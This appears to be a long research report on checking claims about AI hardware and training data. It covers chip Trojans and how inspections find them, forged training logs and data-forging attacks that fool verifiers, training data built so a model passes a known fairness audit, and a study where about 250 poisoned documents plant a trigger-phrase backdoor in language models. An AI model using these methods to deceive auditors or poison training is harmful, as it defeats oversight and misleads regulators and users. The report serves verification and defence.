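To raise the chance to 95%, the customer would have to destroy about 25,900 chips, more than a quarter of the order. A rough estimate for inspecting one large accelerator is $6.4 million, so even the 299 checks would cost $1.9 billion.

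An accelerator of about 800 square millimetres nearly fills the area that a mask can print at once, so a change to the mask appears in every chip printed with it. The customer needs to examine only one chip for each set of masks. A mask for smaller chips holds several copies of the design. If an attacker alters one copy out of 20, 5% of the chips are bad, and checking 59 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

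Examining more chips doesn't help if the method can't detect the change. If an attacker has swapped a cell in the mask for one that looks identical, 299 pictures won't reveal the swap any more than one would.

The case for accreditation is therefore stronger when only a few chips are altered, and the case for inspection is stronger when every chip is, as long as the layout is clean and the designer has avoided look-alike cells. A developer who trains a large model has to worry about both kinds of alteration.

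### Tests that leave the chip working

If a test didn't destroy the chip, the customer could run it on the entire order, and it wouldn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a scan catches 8 of the 10 altered chips and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. The laboratory would then have to take apart 108 chips instead of 25,900, and would almost certainly find the attack.

Side-channel testing measures a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions to find anything unusual. But unaltered chips also differ from each other. Suppose a Trojan adds 0.01% to a chip's power use, and manufacturing variation makes chips of the same design differ by about 5%. The Trojan's effect is 500 times smaller than the normal differences. A more precise meter wouldn't help, because those differences are in the chips themselves. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine side-channel and functional tests because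 the tests are cheap, but don't consider them a substitute for looking at the circuit.

Measuring a chip one small area at a time improves the chance of finding a hidden change. If 100 extra gates are hidden among a million, they make up 0.01% of the total, but in a region of 10,000 gates they make up 1%. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) takes this approach, using a diamond sensor to map the magnetic fields above a working chip. Its software learns without labelled examples of good and bad chips, since the customer may not have any. In the paper's scenario, a foundry puts a Trojan in part of a batch of at least 100 bank cards. The study does not cover analogue or doping Trojans, which are among the hardest for other tests to detect.

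USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) describes a way to image a chip's circuits in detail with X-rays without destroying the chip. Levi, one of the developers, suggested that the method could become part of a certification process for chips in computers and communications equipment. He also said that companies would no longer be able to hide intellectual property in chips, which may explain why some would not welcome the method. The remaining obstacles were speed and resolution. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reported that X-ray methods with enough resolution still needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Infrared imaging needs far simpler equipment but shows less detail.

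The US government may pay for another attempt. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give OBSIDIA Semiconductors up to $34 million to develop non-invasive systems that identify counterfeit and malicious components. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* says this is not a final award. The department still has to investigate and approve it, and would take a minority stake in the company in return. OBSIDIA describes its business in its SEMI member profile as authenticating chips and verifying their integrity. The government's announcement doesn't explain how the technology works or how small a change it can detect. Recognising a counterfeit is usually much easier than finding two swapped cells, so a system that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

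### Inspecting wafers during production

An inspector has to dig through the layers of a finished chip. During production, a microscope can examine each layer while it is still on the surface, without damaging it.

IBM applied for a patent in January 2019 on checking chips for changes during manufacturing. *Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020) describes a method in which an electron microscope scans every chip on the wafer after each major patterning step and compares it with the original design. If a pattern doesn't match, the foundry removes the wafer. A third party, such as the customer, would control the microscope, and only that party would know the reference design stored in it.

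A second machine gives each chip an identity by damaging some bits in a small block of memory. Nobody can see the damage during production, but an electrical test reveals it at the end. The customer can then check that the delivered chips are the ones that passed inspection.

Inspecting the patterns as the foundry makes them might also catch some changes that are hard to see later. Before doping, the foundry covers the wafer with a patterned film that determines where the added elements go. An inspector examining that film could notice a wrong opening, whereas the finished chip would show only a faint difference in brightness. Leobandung and Haensch mention patterning steps in general and don't make this argument, but it follows from the method.

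The main obstacle is time. At 5 nm per pixel, an image of one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip has 32 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 100 million pixels per second would take 3.7 days to image that layer, and more than seven months to image the same layer on all 60 or so chips on a wafer. Microscopes with many beams are faster, but an accelerator has dozens of layers. Full inspection therefore seems realistic only for small chips or for a few critical areas, such as the root of trust. A foundry would also have to let a customer install a sealed machine on a production line that other customers use.

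*ML-Enabled Assured Microelectronics Manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the University of Southern California, aims to avoid the delay by using measurements that foundries already make. Software would assemble them into a picture of each layer, remove the foundry's legitimate corrections and compare the result with the design to catch any swapped or added mask. Because routine measurements cover only part of the chip at limited resolution, a neural network would sharpen the pictures and fill in the missing regions.

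Filling in missing regions with a neural network is risky when the purpose is to detect sabotage. The network fills gaps with patterns like those in its training data, which normally come from unaltered circuits. If the Trojan is in a region nobody measured, the network could replace it with a clean pattern. Jacob and colleagues' method would be safer if it marked the filled-in regions as unchecked and sent some of them for a real scan.

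### Known cases

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a Trojan being inserted at a foundry. The researchers created the Trojans in the experiments above.

The best-known allegations concern stages other than chip fabrication. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Super Micro's server boards during assembly. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods found an undocumented way into a configurable chip with military uses. They attributed it to the chip's designer, which denied that it was a backdoor.

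Tampering at foundries may be rare. The specialists at the 2013 workshop considered it harder and less likely than tampering with the design, and thought manufacturing flaws were a more likely cause of wrong behaviour. A spy agency also has easier options, such as attacking the software or intercepting a delivery.

But hardly anyone is looking for these Trojans. To estimate how rare they are, we would need to know how many chips laboratories have taken apart and compared with a layout. If laboratories had examined one chip from each of 3,000 randomly chosen production runs and found nothing, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of runs contained a change they could detect. Companies and governments don't publish such counts, and an intelligence agency that found a Trojan might keep it secret to study it.

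### An experiment to compare the two approaches

The existing experiments test inspection alone, mostly on old processes and with changes that exist only in files. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of accreditation. A direct comparison would need a foundry willing to let people try to sabotage it.

GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta would be a good place for a first test, because it takes both commercial and accredited orders. An independent organiser could order many small production runs of a test chip, half under each set of rules. With the owner's permission, a team that included cleared employees would try to alter some of the runs and would leave the rest alone. They would swap cells, change doping and add small circuits, sometimes in the mask and sometimes on only a few wafers.

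One group would then receive the layout and a sample of chips, and another would receive only the custody records, edit logs and audit reports. Neither would know how many runs were altered. The organiser would count how many attempted changes the accredited line's rules prevented, how many altered runs each group identified, how often each group wrongly flagged an unaltered run, and what the work cost. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of a certain kind of change, a group would have to find 29 out of 29 such changes. That is nearly five times the six swaps per chip in the 2023 study.

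If the inspectors found nearly all the mask changes, restricting buyers to accredited foundries would be hard to justify as a defence against such changes. If cleared employees got their changes past the accredited line's controls without the auditors noticing, the case for accreditation would be much weaker. If the rules stopped most attempts to alter a few wafers and the inspectors missed such alterations, accreditation would be worth its cost for the most sensitive chips. Before applying the results to AI accelerators, the organiser would have to repeat the inspection at 5 nm or 3 nm, where a set of masks costs many millions of dollars.

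## Can a data record be false or incomplete and still pass?

An inspector who suspects a chip can compare it with its layout, but there is no physical object to compare with a data record. A verifier can check the record's signature and hashes, and may be able to repeat parts of the training. A wrong record can pass all these checks, sometimes without the developer knowing of the error.

### Honest mistakes

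Developers often copy a dataset's licence label from the website where they downloaded it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked how reliable those labels are. A team of lawyers and machine-learning specialists traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning language models. They compared the licence each dataset's creators had chosen with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

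The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the review reduced that figure to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases. Those percentages appear to include restricted datasets with no listed licence, so outright errors were less common, though still numerous. Hugging Face listed 122 of the 432 datasets that the reviewers found to be limited to non-commercial or academic use as open to commercial use. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence. If a developer copies such a label into a signed record, the signature will be valid even though the licence is wrong.

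Restrictions can also disappear when someone builds a dataset from older material. A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use.

The largest developers have similar trouble. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined ten of them, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* says the two-year programme found that many developers don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contain personal information. A developer that doesn't know this can't accurately fill in the privacy entry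 of a data record, even if it is honest.

Many companies publish too little for anyone to find their mistakes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on data properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, and a model that has already seen the test questions will look more capable than it is. The European disclosure law had had little effect by March 2026, when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no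 published summaries from the leading developers.

IBM scored 100% in both data categories, so a commercial company can disclose this information. But the index relies on companies' own reports and public documents, and companies get credit for an answer without a test of whether it is true.

### Forged training histories

Researchers soon found ways to forge the logs that proofs of learning depend on, which could let a thief pass as the trainer of a stolen model. In the simplest forgery, the thief presents the finished weights as the starting point and claims that no further training was necessary. Verifiers can block this by requiring random starting weights, but the thief can then save points on a line between random weights and the stolen ones as checkpoints. The thief can design data that would produce the steps between those checkpoints, or hope that the verifier retrains too few segments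 to notice.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes another forgery that exploits the verifier's tolerance for small errors. Suppose the verifier accepts an error of up to 1 unit per segment, and the stolen weights are 500 units from the random starting point. The thief claims to have trained so slowly that the data barely changed the weights, but moves them just under 1 unit towards the stolen model in each segment. When the verifier retrains a segment, the result is within the tolerance. After a little over 500 segments, the logged weights reach those of the stolen model.

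Chang and colleagues write that nobody has fixed this weakness. But Choi and colleagues' test should catch it, because it divides the error by the distance the weights moved. Nearly all the movement in this forgery is error, so the ratio would be around 100% or more, compared with a few percent for an honest segment.

Some verifiers look only at the checkpoints, because the training data may be private. Chang and colleagues also defeated one such method, which compares six properties of the training history. Five of them came out the same for an honest record and a forged one. The sixth, the largest jump between neighbouring checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller in an honest record, but it was larger, at 0.021 compared with 0.019 in the forgery.

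Another proposed defence also keeps the training data private. The verifier takes part of the claimed training history and creates artificial images that would push a model along the same path. If the history is real, the path should contain traces of real data, and the artificial images should be useful for training. The verifier trains new models on each claimant's images, tests them on real photographs, and accepts the record whose images give the highest accuracy.

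In experiments with small image models, the honest record beat all seven forgeries when the verifier created enough images. Its accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery, and the margin tended to grow with larger models and a harder dataset. With too few images, a forgery could win, and in one case the honest record's accuracy was only 0.54 times that of the best forgery.

This is a promising way to settle a dispute between two people who claim the same model, but it doesn't suit a verifier checking a single developer's list of data. The method picks the best of several records, and a developer describing its own model has no competing record to compare against. Like proof of learning, it assumes that a forger wants to spend less than the original training cost. A few hundred secret documents among billions would probably not make the artificial data any worse.

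A developer can also mislead an auditor with a true record of carefully chosen data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) assumes that a developer knows some of the cases an auditor will use to test a model for fairness. The researchers built training data that made the model treat those cases fairly and others unfairly. The difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision was close to 0 on the auditor's cases and close to 1, the worst possible value, on new ones. A cryptographic proof that the model had passed the audit would still have been correct. The models were simple decision trees, so the result may not carry over directly to language models. It does support Liang and colleagues' rule that the auditor picks the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights.

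### Different data, the same weights

A training log is a bit like a bank statement. The listed transactions should account for the change in balance, but a different list could give the same total. Similarly, someone could replace some of the documents in a training log with others that change the weights in almost the same way. Researchers call this "forging".

Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts y as w × x. If the loss is ½(wx − y)², training changes w by

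−η(wx − y)x,

where η is the learning rate. Let w start at 0 and η be 0.1. Training on the example x = 2, y = 3 changes w to 0.6. Training on x = 1, y = 6 also changes it to 0.6. A verifier who repeats the step with either example gets exactly the same weight and can't tell which one the developer used.

A language model has billions of weights, and a substitute has to produce nearly the right change in all of them. Thudi and colleagues therefore searched for a substitute among random batches, the groups of examples that a model learns from in one step. They drew many batches without the example they wanted to hide and kept the one whose effect was closest to the original. They also proved that for two datasets drawn from the same source, a close match becomes almost certain as the batches grow without limit, because the averages of two very large random samples are nearly equal.

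*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, by Kong and colleagues, argues that a developer could deny using a document and produce a forged log as evidence. The developer would replace the disputed document wherever it appears in the log, without retraining the model.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether forged batches would fool a careful verifier. They trained four small models and repeated the training steps to measure the ordinary differences caused by hardware and software. They then forged batches with the published methods and compared the resulting errors with these differences. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary difference in two common number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, which stores fewer digits. A verifier who had measured the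 ordinary differences beforehand would have caught these forgeries easily.

Hiding one example was much easier. If a batch contains 100 examples, the other 99 stay the same and account for most of the change in the weights. In bfloat16, the error from replacing one example in 100 was sometimes no larger than an ordinary difference, and otherwise about ten times larger. A good substitute was hard to find early in training, but an example that the model already predicted well had little effect on the weights and was easy to replace. Since a forger has to replace every appearance of the example, one bad match could reveal the forgery.

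Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries can't fool an informed verifier. That seems right for large substitutions, but I'm more cautious about single documents in large language models. The largest model they tested had 5.7 million weights. Developers usually train large language models in bfloat16 or even less precise formats, and each batch may contain thousands of documents.

Differences in hardware also make the error limit hard to set. A verifier who repeats training steps on one type of GPU might measure differences of about 10⁻⁸, but an honest developer who used another type might produce a difference of 10⁻⁶. A limit loose enough for that developer would also accept errors 100 times as large from a forger.

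Baluta and colleagues would accept no error. They argue that the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce every step exactly, and they proved that existing forging methods can't achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues got exact matches on the same type of GPU, but only after turning off a setting that changes the order of calculations. A verifier using a different type of GPU would need something like Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log.

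An exact match would still not rule out every forgery, as the one-weight model shows. For larger networks, Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many substitute batches may have exactly the same effect, but that most of these are not valid data. For example, an image might need a pixel with a brightness of −3.7. They suspect that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible even for quite simple models, but they haven't proved it.

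### Proving that nothing else was used

Proving that a developer used a listed document is much easier than proving that it used nothing else. Memorisation tests work only on documents that the verifier has, so the only general way to rule out other training data is to account for every change to the weights, from the random starting point to the finished model.

A full cryptographic proof of training would do this, as would a secure enclave that accepts only listed files. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines a proof of training with a check that every training example is on an approved list. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to the records it has authorised, the company commits to its training data, and an auditor checks both the training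 and the authorisation without seeing the records.

Checking one example against the list takes 4.5 milliseconds and adds 20 kilobytes to the proof, however long the list is. At that rate, a billion documents would take one machine 52 days and produce 20 terabytes of proofs, which a large developer could manage. The bottleneck is proving the training itself. Sharma's protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model, and proving one training step on 256 examples takes about three seconds.

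The protocol also cannot yet prove that a model was trained only on authorised data. It uses one kind of commitment to check the training and another to check the authorisation, but does not ensure that both contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records and submit authorised ones for the second check. Sharma calls closing this gap the most important next step.

Even a complete list of training data can omit an influence on the model if another model generated some of the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model that started from the same weights and trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. A record could correctly name every file of numbers without revealing the preference. To trace the preference, an investigator would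 need a record of the model that wrote the numbers.

### Why 99% may not be enough

How complete a record needs to be depends on the question. If a regulator wants to know roughly how much of the training data is in French, a record that covers 99% of the data is enough, because the missing 1% could change the answer by at most about one percentage point. But if the regulator wants to know whether the data includes a small number of malicious documents, the same record may not be enough, because all of them could be in the missing 1%.

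In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, though 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that larger training sets would be harder to poison because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

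For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A record that covered 99% of the training data would leave out 2.6 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the documents contained. The record would have to cover more than 99.9998% of the tokens to rule out a gap large enough for all 250 documents.

Retraining a sample of segments would probably not find them either. Suppose a developer divides this run into 1,000 segments and hides all 250 documents in a single segment. A verifier who retrains 50 random segments has a 5% chance of picking that one. Even in that segment, the poisoned documents would make up only 0.16% of the data, about a thirtieth of the 5% addition that Choi and colleagues noticed when they retrained one of their own segments.

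The experiment is limited because gibberish is a simple, fairly harmless behaviour to teach. The researchers don't know whether the number of documents would stay constant for much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. Later training may also weaken the effect. But a safety investigator still can't assume that a small omission is harmless.

A complete record wouldn't necessarily reveal poisoned text, since an outside attacker could plant it in web pages that the developer copies and lists honestly. If documents average 1,000 tokens, an investigator would have to read about 3 million at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would still have to recognise it. The record becomes much more useful once someone discovers a poisoned page, because any developer with a full list of hashes can search for exact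 copies of it in minutes. If the list is partial, finding no match doesn't rule out that the developer used the page.

### Tests that need no cooperation

An author or regulator may want to check what a model was trained on without relying on the developer's records. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether particular data were in a model's training set. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts a text, on the theory that it will predict a text better if it was trained on that text.

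The theory works poorly for large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and found that in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. The models had trained on most texts only about once, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it. Choi and colleagues got a clearer signal because they had checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on each text. An outsider usually has only the finished model, in which much of the effect has faded.

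Tests that use more computation do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how much difference the text made. On models with up to a billion parameters, the test's area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the test can tell which is which 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

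Such a test is risky to use as evidence. Suppose it detects 5% of the texts the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If an investigator tests 10,000 texts, of which the developer used 100, the test will flag about 5 of those and 99 that the developer didn't use. Only about one in 20 of the flagged texts would be from the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that nobody can establish the false-positive rate, the 1% in that example, for a real model. Measuring it properly would require a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the disputed text, which the developer won't provide and the investigator can't afford to train.

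Researchers often use texts published after the model's training ended as a substitute, because the model can't have been trained on them. But newer texts also mention newer events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that sorted texts by clues such as dates and vocabulary, without using the model at all. On several standard test collections, these classifiers separated the "seen" texts from the "unseen" ones better than published membership tests did. High scores on those collections may therefore show only that the two sets of texts differ.

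One reply is to test a whole collection instead of a single text. If a model predicts a published article better than a comparable unpublished one in 52% of pairs, a single pair is very weak evidence that the model trained on the published article. But with 10,000 independent pairs, it should predict the published article better about 5,200 times, compared with about 5,000 if it had seen neither set. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 30,000 tries. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this approach to identify parts of the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, with no false positives in their experiments. The weakness is that the test needs comparable unpublished text. A newspaper might have suitable unpublished articles, but a novelist's rejected drafts probably differ from the finished book.

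Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage, which coincidence can't plausibly explain. This works only for texts the model has memorised, so a failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

The other kind is a random marker planted before training. An author could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to hide in a web page, and keep the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on that string, the probability that it predicts the published string better than all the others is exactly 1 in 1,000. Calculating this doesn't require a second model, because the author can compare the published string with the 999 secret ones.

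However, markers have to be conspicuous to work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted "copyright traps" in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Traps of moderate length remained undetectable after 100 repetitions. Long traps repeated 1,000 times could be detected with an AUC of 0.75. A developer who removes repeated text, as most do, may delete such a trap without looking for it. Markers also can't help anyone whose work went online without one.

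### Tests of a model's ancestry

A developer who claims to have trained a model from scratch may have started with someone else's weights, in which case the data record omits the data used to train those weights. This omission is easier to detect than leaving out a single document, because it affects the whole model.

If both sets of weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from random weights would match only by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 210 pairs of public models this way and correctly identified every related pair.

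Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for whether a model was built on another, even when its weights are secret. Models tend to retain texts from late in training better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled its training data randomly, an unrelated model should show no bias toward texts that came late in that order, but a model built on the original may. Because the order is random, the test's false-positive rate is known. The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting the result by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less.

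The six weaker results mean that a developer who passes the test could still have used the older model. The investigator also needs the older model's training order, which few companies publish. And a comparison of weights would not detect a developer who copied no weights but trained a new model on the older one's answers.

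## What a standard must contain for the claims to be checkable

A standard lets a developer and a verifier agree on what counts as good enough evidence before they know the result. Without that agreement, two honest people can look at the same evidence about a chip or a dataset and disagree about whether it is good enough. Suppose a verifier retrains part of a developer's run and gets weights that differ from the logged ones by 4%. If nobody set a limit beforehand, and the developer calls this a match while the verifier calls it a failure, each will suspect the other of choosing the rule that suits them.

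Many rules are too loose to make claims checkable. If a law requires developers only to document the provenance of their training data, a developer can comply with a page of web addresses, and nobody can say what would count as a false record.

### Seven points to settle in advance

A standard for chips or training data has to settle at least seven points:

1. The claim and its scope. For a model, the standard has to say whether "trained" includes fine-tuning, text that other models generated, and any older weights the developer started from. For a chip, it has to say whether the claim covers the memory and the wiring layer or only the processor.
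2. The adversary: who might be lying, who might be helping them, and how much they can spend.
3. The evidence: what the developer or chip maker hands over, in what format, and the reference values that the checker compares it with.
4. The test: how the checker makes the comparison, how often it misses a false claim, and how often it fails an honest one.
5. The checker: who may do the work, what ties they may have to the company, and what they are allowed to see.
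6. The period of validity: when the result lapses, who can withdraw it earlier, and how users find out.
7. The consequence of failing, or of refusing the test.

The rest of a standard depends on which adversary it assumes. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. A signed log may be enough to deter a company whose employees could go to the press, but a government could order the developer, the foundry and the auditor to tell the same lie. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI should be tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. A standard for tamper evidence is also easier to write, because a laboratory can break into ten sealed servers and count how often the inspectors notice, whereas it can't show that nobody will ever break in.

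Reference values are often hard to get because they belong to somebody else. An inspector can't compare a chip with its layout unless the designer provides it, so the standard has to specify who keeps a copy of the layout and who may open it. Participants at a NIST workshop on chip security discussed measurements based on shared reference data sets, which should help different laboratories get comparable results.

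Even a low false-alarm rate can make a standard unworkable. Suppose an auditor repeats 10,000 training steps, and each comparison wrongly fails an honest developer one time in 1,000. The chance that the honest developer passes every comparison is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The standard must either require a more reliable test or specify how many failures an auditor will tolerate. If it allows some failures, a dishonest developer can try to stay within the limit.

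*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same problem between governments. A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but governments can cheat safely if it accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice.

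Cankaya also borrows a rule from cryptography for how severe the consequences must be. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, C the cost of getting caught, and G the expected gain. Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that publishes a false summary of its training data in Europe. The maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected fine is at most €30 million, so a developer who saved €100 million by not paying for books would still come out ahead. A better test and a larger penalty can substitute for each other, up to a point.

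Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and says findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For a model, it makes sense to tie the result to the hash of the weights, because further fine-tuning produces a different model. A chip's result will usually need to be withdrawn because of a discovery elsewhere, such as a stolen signing key or a Trojan in another chip made from the same masks. Someone then has to publish the withdrawal, and users' software has to check for it.

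### What existing schemes supply

The main schemes each cover some of these points:

| | Defence accreditation | NSA levels of assurance | NIST and SEMI traceability | OASIS data standard | C2PA | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Partly: the supplier's service, not the chip | Yes: no hidden functions, at a stated level | Partly: origin and custody | Partly: a dataset, not a training run | Yes: who signed which files | Partly: a summary of sources |
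| Adversary | Not graded | Yes: five factors | Mainly counterfeiters | None stated | Partly: anyone who alters signed files | None stated |
| Evidence and reference values | Partly: clearances, audits and custody records | Partly: a choice of methods, with the approved design as reference | Still under discussion | Partly: a format for descriptions | Yes: hashes and signatures | Partly: a form without hashes |
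| Test and error rates | Audits, with no published rates | Tests, with no published rates | None yet | None | Yes: a false match is practically impossible | None |
| Checker | DMEA | The military programme and its contractors | Independent auditors proposed | Not specified | Anyone who has the files | The EU's AI Office, which doesn't check individual works |
| Validity | Annual review | Not fixed | None yet | Records carry a date | Signing certificates expire, and issuers can revoke them | Developers update the summary after further training |
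| Consequence of failure | Loss of accreditation | The programme fixes the problem or accepts the risk | None yet | None | Software reports the mismatch | Fines |

The chip and data schemes have almost opposite gaps. The NSA's chip guidance describes the adversary in detail but gives an outsider no standard record to check. OASIS and C2PA offer such records for data but say little about who might lie in them. C2PA's check is the only one with a known error rate, but it covers only whether the files have changed since somebody signed them, which is easy to test. The EU template is backed by large fines but contains little that anyone could test.

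None of the six gives a measured rate for overlooking a hardware Trojan or an undisclosed training document, so using them all together would still leave the most important numbers missing.

A published standard may also go unused. Several industry groups have worked out how to link permanent chip identities to certificates, but Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* calls the implementation "spotty, at best". The specialists NIST consulted in 2024 found that existing standards were scattered among many organisations and often out of date. They asked for "living standards" that change with the technology, and for a procedure to retire old ones. Each certificate would then have to name the version of the standard the checker applied.

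### Conformity assessment in late 2026

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) distinguishes an audit, an independent examination against defined requirements, from assurance, the formal opinion the auditor then gives to outsiders. Companies can already buy both for AI, but mostly for claims about things other than provenance.

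The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It covers how an organisation manages AI, and one of its controls asks for a documented process for recording where data came from. An auditor can therefore certify the process without testing the record for any particular model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, but even a competent certifier still needs a test to apply. The requirements do address a real problem. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them are AI developers.

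The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the detailed standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, and another draft, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality and governance. The work has run late, and the EU has moved the deadline for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These standards don't cover the training summaries for general-purpose models, so finishing them won't make the EU template a way to check those summaries.

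The AI Act's procedure for some biometric systems is closer to what is needed to check provenance claims. An independent body examines the technical documents and the quality system, and can access the training data where relevant. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a pilot service for this procedure on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI did not yet have the official designation it needs to issue formal certificates, so the service helps companies prepare.

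BSI also launched a test for applications built on large language models, but it measures qualities such as correctness and toxicity, which reveal little about where the training data came from. In BSI's research, only 28% of business leaders knew what data sources their companies' AI models used.

NIST is trying to speed up standards development by writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over and develop. One topic it chose in 2025 is documentation of datasets and models. Its prototype for tracing chips is at a similarly early stage.

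### Whom each way of keeping secrets requires one to trust

A checker has to see enough to catch a lie, but developers worry about what else the checker will see. The simplest solution is to use vetted auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or on monitored computers, much as outside teams examine a company's secrets before a takeover. The developer has to trust the auditors not to leak anything, and everyone else has to trust that they are competent and honest, because nobody else can see the evidence.

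A secure enclave replaces some of this trust in people with trust in a chip. The developer can load its data into the enclave and the auditor can load a test, without either having to show theirs to the other. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100s, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Both sides then depend on the companies that designed and made the chip, loaded its keys and ran the attestation service. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* distinguishes attacks on a finished enclave from attacks by people in its supply chain, and describes the second problem as less explored and more in need of fundamental research. Ansari also thinks enclaves need more research and development before governments can rely on them to check AI accelerators.

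With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware to check a claim. If a corrupted chip produces a bad proof, the verifier's own computer will almost certainly reject it. But a Trojan in the developer's machine could still leak data meant to stay secret. The verifier also has to trust the proof software and read the statement carefully, because a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

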